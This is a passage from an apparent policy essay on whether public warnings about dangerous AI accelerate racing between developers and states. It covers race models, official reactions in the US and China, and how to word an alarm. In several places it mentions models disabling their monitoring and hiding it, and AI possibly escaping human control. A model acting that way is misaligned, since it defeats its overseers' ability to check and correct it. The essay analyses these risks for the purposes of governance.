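Some of what looks like a response to Coxon had started earlier. Lichtenberg includes Sanders's legislation in the immediate political response, but Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer." Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by 14 September. They can't have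 written many of those in the six days after Coxon resigned.

The resignation's effect on Amodei's essay is harder to judge. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes *The New York Times* as saying that the 3,800-word essay came out just days after the resignation. Amodei gave other reasons for writing it. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and he discussed the attack on Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet". He had also signed the July letter. A chief executive with these concerns might well have published something similar that autumn anyway, and the resignation may have affected only when he did it and how strongly he put it.

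Cruz's remark and the British proposals can be credited to Coxon with more confidence, because they came within two days, while Coxon was the main topic of discussion. They were also the easiest responses to make. The accord came three weeks later, after two chief executives had asked for a slowdown and several polls had shown that voters were worried, so nobody can say how much one resignation contributed to it.

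These five cases are also a biased sample, because writers remember the warnings that attracted notice. Other researchers have presumably left with similar fears and posted warnings that a few hundred people read. Including those warnings would lower the average effect, though it wouldn't change how much a successful one can achieve.

Better evidence could come from the drafts of Amodei's essay, if historians are eventually able to read them and see which parts predate 8 September. Congressional staff could also say whether a senator changed position on a particular bill that week, and why. Until then, the most useful comparison may be with the break-in itself, which led California to sue OpenAI. None of the five warnings has yet led to a similar case, in which a court could order a company to act.

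Three months is also a short time in which to judge what effect Coxon had. California enacted whistleblower protections for some AI workers in September 2025, fifteen months after employees asked companies for similar ones in their letter on the right to warn. If the letter contributed to the law, someone judging its effect in September 2024, three months after the letter, would have missed that.

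The leaders in the invented case have four months left, not fifteen. They could hope to have the public's attention by the morning after a warning, statements from senators within two days and a voluntary accord within three weeks, but they could not count on a new law in time. They would therefore do better to ask for things that need no legislation, such as a rival's agreement to suspend one kind of training, or an investigation under a state attorney general's existing powers.

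## Whether an alarm would speed up the race

The rival in the invented case will read the company's warning too. The company wants the rival to conclude that models of this strength are dangerous, but the rival may also conclude that it is behind and should hurry. If it then cuts its safety testing to catch up, the warning could make a catastrophe more likely.

An alarm could speed up the race in three ways:

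- Rivals learn that something is possible.
- Rivals learn how far behind they are.
- Governments decide that the technology matters for national power, and fund projects or take them over.

Knowing that something can be done often makes it much easier to do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that in 1939 and 1940 scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it increased its funding enormously. AI companies react to such news much faster. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made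 a breakthrough, without needing to be told the method.

Learning that they are behind can make people more reckless, even when nothing new seems possible. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development more. But the players who took risks mainly endangered themselves, and a company might behave better or worse when the danger falls on everybody.

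The American response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik is the standard example of a government joining a race. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. He changed his mind after the Soviet launch in October 1957, and an American satellite followed four months later.

However, companies give rivals this sort of information whenever they launch a product. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra just before Jacob Coxon resigned, and his posts contained no technical results, so competitors can't have learned much from them. In the invented case, the rival already has a model of similar strength, so it knows that one is possible. Other developers, or a foreign government that had not been paying attention, might still learn something from the alarm.

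### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and no other team builds one. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

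A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, a company with a capability of 1.5 and a rival with 1.2, and that *µ* is 2 and *e* is 1. If each knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing only its own choice, each sets its safety at half its capability. The company chooses 0.75 and the rival 0.6. The company wins by 0.75 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

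Now suppose both capabilities become public. The rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it will abandon every precaution if that might let it win. Doing so would give it a score of 1.2. The company has to match that score to stay ahead, which limits its safety level to 0.3. The company still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

The result would be very different if the rival's capability were only 0.3. The company could then take every precaution, score 0.5 and still win, so publicity would cut the chance of disaster from 25% to zero. With these settings, publicity raises the danger whenever the weaker team has more than half the leader's capability. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have:

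| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing already has an even chance of winning. Cutting corners would improve that chance slightly, but would also endanger a victory the team might have had anyway.

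More knowledge can reduce the danger, even in this model. If *µ* and *e* are both 0.5, the danger is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both. Capability varies so little in this case that both teams take large risks anyway, but a leader who knows it has a clear advantage can take less risk.

The model helps explain how an alarm could backfire, but its percentages are not forecasts. It also compares complete secrecy between teams with complete openness, whereas an alarm would give a rival only a rough idea of one company's capability.

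A government could add to the danger by entering the race. With full publicity and *e* at 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53%. But a government that merged two competing projects would leave one fewer team, which Armstrong and his colleagues think usually reduces the danger. Such a takeover could slow the race at home but convince another country that it needs its own project.

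### What an alarm might change

Armstrong and his colleagues hold enmity fixed, but changing it is a large part of the purpose of an alarm. Suppose a team values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and thinks a disaster would be no worse than losing. Its enmity, *e*, is then 1. If an alarm leads the team to value a disaster at −100, losing falls halfway between disaster and victory, and *e* drops to 0.5.

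If both teams come to think this way, the chance of disaster under full publicity is 23%, down from 33% at the start, when they knew less about each other and feared disaster less. The alarm would have made everyone safer even though it revealed both teams' capabilities. On these numbers, this holds as long as *e* is below about 0.76, which happens once both teams value a disaster at about −31 or worse.

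An alarm could also change how much the teams think a small lead matters. In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their model, a team's chance of winning depends on its lead multiplied by a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. When *m* is 0 the race is a coin toss, and when *m* is very large even the slightest lead decides the race.

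In one example with high enmity, they found that publicity was more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* was above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65% chance of winning. Below it, luck matters more and publicity is safer, because a team gains little by cutting corners to overtake a close rival.

They suggest that governments probably think a race is more decisive when they expect rapid progress. This is a problem for people who warn that AI will soon improve itself, because their warning could make the race seem more decisive. Many alarms about superintelligence include both a warning that we may lose control of it, which gives a rival a reason to be careful, and a claim that whoever gets there first will pull away from everyone else, which gives the rival a reason to hurry. The speaker can't choose which of these a general or a finance minister will remember.

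Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how vague boasts can speed up a race. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the country built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A few chosen cases can't test a theory, but this one suggests that a company should avoid hinting at capabilities it won't describe.

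In the models described so far, each team makes one choice, but real companies can watch each other and respond, which changes the effect of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

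In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms care only about money, yet they sometimes hold back. Suppose their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, but only 5% if both slowed down enough for safety research to keep up. Slowing down together would then be more profitable than racing if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5% a year. Each firm may still be tempted to race while the other holds back, so an agreement can fail even when the risk is higher than that. But when the risk is high enough, steady racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

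In this model, an alarm that raised a rival's estimate of the yearly risk from 3% to 8% could make racing unprofitable. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its newest models can build a larger lead before the other responds. Armstrong and his colleagues found nearly the opposite. If a team can choose its safety level only once, learning that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut corners. If the race continues, the same information also lets the team see whether the rival is keeping to a slower pace.

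A warning will speed up or slow down a rival only if the rival believes it. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the way it was presented "fear-based marketing", according to Ding. A competitor that sees a warning as marketing will probably doubt the danger more than the capability.

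### When racing outweighs the benefit

The threshold formula for warning used *a* for the amount by which an alarm cuts the chance of catastrophe when the danger is real. Let *r* be the amount by which it raises that chance through faster racing. The net benefit of the alarm is then *a* − *r*, and warning pays when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + (*a* − *r*)*L*),

provided that *a* is greater than *r*. With the numbers from the earlier starting case, in which *a* is five percentage points, racing raises the bar like this:

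| Increase in the chance of catastrophe from racing (*r*) | Warning pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 2 points | 25% |
| 4 points | 50% |
| 5 points or more | Never |

A small amount of racing makes little difference to how confident a developer must be about the danger to justify an alarm, but the required confidence rises steeply as *r* approaches *a*. Once *r* exceeds *a*, even certainty doesn't justify an alarm. A false alarm can also start a race, so *F* should include that harm.

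Ding's model allows *r* to depend on how the rival interprets a warning. A laboratory finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. If the laboratory publishes, defenders respond, for example by repairing vulnerable software. In Ding's numerical example, their response cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points, but a rival that speeds up adds four. The warning doesn't mention how advanced the laboratory is, so the rival has to guess. It speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced.

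Advanced laboratories find such evidence more often, and make up 70% of the laboratories that have it. But they also lose more when a rival chases them, so they stay silent more often. The rival takes this into account and doesn't always speed up after a warning. In one version of the example, it speeds up after 61% of warnings. On average, racing then adds about 2.4 points to the risk, but each warning still reduces the risk by about 0.6 points overall.

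If every laboratory were obliged to publish its evidence, the advanced ones could no longer hide, and the rival would put the chance that it was facing an advanced laboratory at 70%. It would then speed up after every warning. Racing would add four points of risk and the defenders would remove three, so each warning would make an accident more likely.

A voluntary warning can also be evidence that warning is safer than staying silent. Ding shows that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when it expects the protection to outweigh the danger from added racing. A duty backed by penalties would weaken that evidence, because some companies would warn merely to avoid punishment.

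This is a good reason to keep the obligation narrow, but not to drop it. The figures are invented, and a last-resort alarm about a model that could escape within months might prevent far more than three points of risk. Companies also have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to the race, such as protecting their share price. Ding finds that when a company would bear little of the harm from an accident, a modest reward for warning can make everyone safer.

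Any exception for racing would be easy to abuse, since a company that wanted to stay silent could always say it feared provoking its rivals. The outside evaluator in the model clause would judge this better than the company. If the company claimed that *r* was larger than *a*, the evaluator could examine the argument and allow a delay, but the company could not approve its own delay.

Private warnings avoid much of the problem because the rival doesn't hear them. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the example, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the total reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. This result supports telling officials first, as the last-resort condition requires.

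### What Washington and Beijing did

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest official statement of the racing view when he said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, that puts *e*, the enmity between teams, close to 1, the value at which a rival's success is as bad as an AI disaster.

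Bessent made the remark on the day Coxon resigned, but he didn't get the idea from the alarm. In June he had already said that America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). Eight days after the resignation, he told Axios that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China in talks that weekend. By November he was describing a new dialogue on superintelligence, in which the two countries would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

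On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's own record of the meeting adds little detail. The agreement is not a pause, and the September warnings may not have caused it. But it is hard to argue from this that the US government responded to an alarm by racing harder.

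Bessent's claim about China is a prediction, and nobody has tested it by offering China a pause that both sides could verify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." The warnings from Anthropic's researchers attracted attention in China, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

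A 16 November article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, which covers the practical challenges of governing AI globally, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also wrote that AI might develop goals people don't expect during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone.

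The essay is evidence that fear of losing control isn't confined to California. If officials in Beijing share that fear, their *e* may be lower than Bessent assumes. However, the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs points out that some people may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay also criticizes unilateral export controls and says that trust between the great powers keeps falling. The Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". A government can worry about a technology and still let its companies build it as fast as they can, as the United States has done.

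It is even harder to tell whether the September warnings changed companies' spending or release plans. The most visible change was a cautious one. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development before Coxon resigned, and Axios attributed that pause to the attack on Hugging Face. Either company could still have been working faster in private.

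Spending over a few months is poor evidence of whether an alarm sped up the race. Companies order chips and lease data centres years ahead, so a large bill in October may reflect a decision made in 2025. Detecting an effect would require comparing what each company did after 8 September with its earlier written plans. Most of those plans are confidential, and the public record doesn't settle the question.

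Soon after Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. The programme had been running since February, and the expansion may have been meant for defence, but people could easily misread the timing as a sign that a competitor was speeding up. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. The fear that alarms cause racing therefore rests mainly on theoretical models and on older races between states. This is enough reason to word a warning carefully, but probably not to withhold it.

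### Wording an alarm to limit racing

A company can describe the danger without advertising the model. The public needs to know how often the model disabled its monitoring and hid that it had done so, but not how the company trained it, how much computing power that took or how well the model does on programming tests. Anthropic's April announcement included summaries of its model's scores alongside the warning, which showed competitors directly how capable the model was. An alarm should leave out such scores and any boast that the model is the most powerful ever built. Evaluators can still see the full results.

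This won't remove the problem entirely. In Ding's model, the warning contains no technical details, but the rival still draws conclusions from the fact that the laboratory found something dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that working together on safety can also advance a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive technology. A joint test of whether models disable their monitors should reveal less than joint research on how to train a safer model, since the companies need to share only the test and its results.

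Speaking jointly with the rival would hide from outsiders which company is ahead. The two companies could run the same tests and publish a combined figure, such as 27 failures in 180 runs. Each could still work out the other's result by subtracting its own, unless a third developer joined. A joint warning would also be harder to dismiss as marketing, because companies rarely help each other advertise. Antitrust law is more likely to obstruct an agreement to stop work than a shared statement about danger. But the company shouldn't wait long for a partner. With four months left, it might give the rival a week to decide and then warn the public alone.

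The warning should come with an offer to slow down that others can check. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other properly, each waits for the other to give in first. In that situation, another frightening statement does little good, because the rival already agrees about the danger and needs to know that it won't be stopping alone.

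Checking is difficult because the same chips can do different work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify restraint as computing power grows, lists three uses for a developer's chips: serving customers, training stronger models and researching safety. An inspector who counts chips can't tell which of these a company is doing. The company and its rival would both have to let evaluators see what their largest computing jobs are for.

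The same study separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one. A promise to stop training addresses only the second. In the hypothetical case, the company should therefore switch off its own model whatever the rival does. It can also propose that both companies suspend training of anything stronger for 60 days and admit the same evaluators within a week, with its own commitment conditional on the rival's.

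Such an offer could fail if a third developer or a secret government laboratory carried on. The new channel between Washington and Beijing might eventually help, but it is for reporting incidents, and nobody has shown that it could be used to verify a pause. If the rival refuses, the company can publish the refusal next to its warning. Officials would then know which company to question first, and the rival would have to explain why it turned down a pause it could have inspected.
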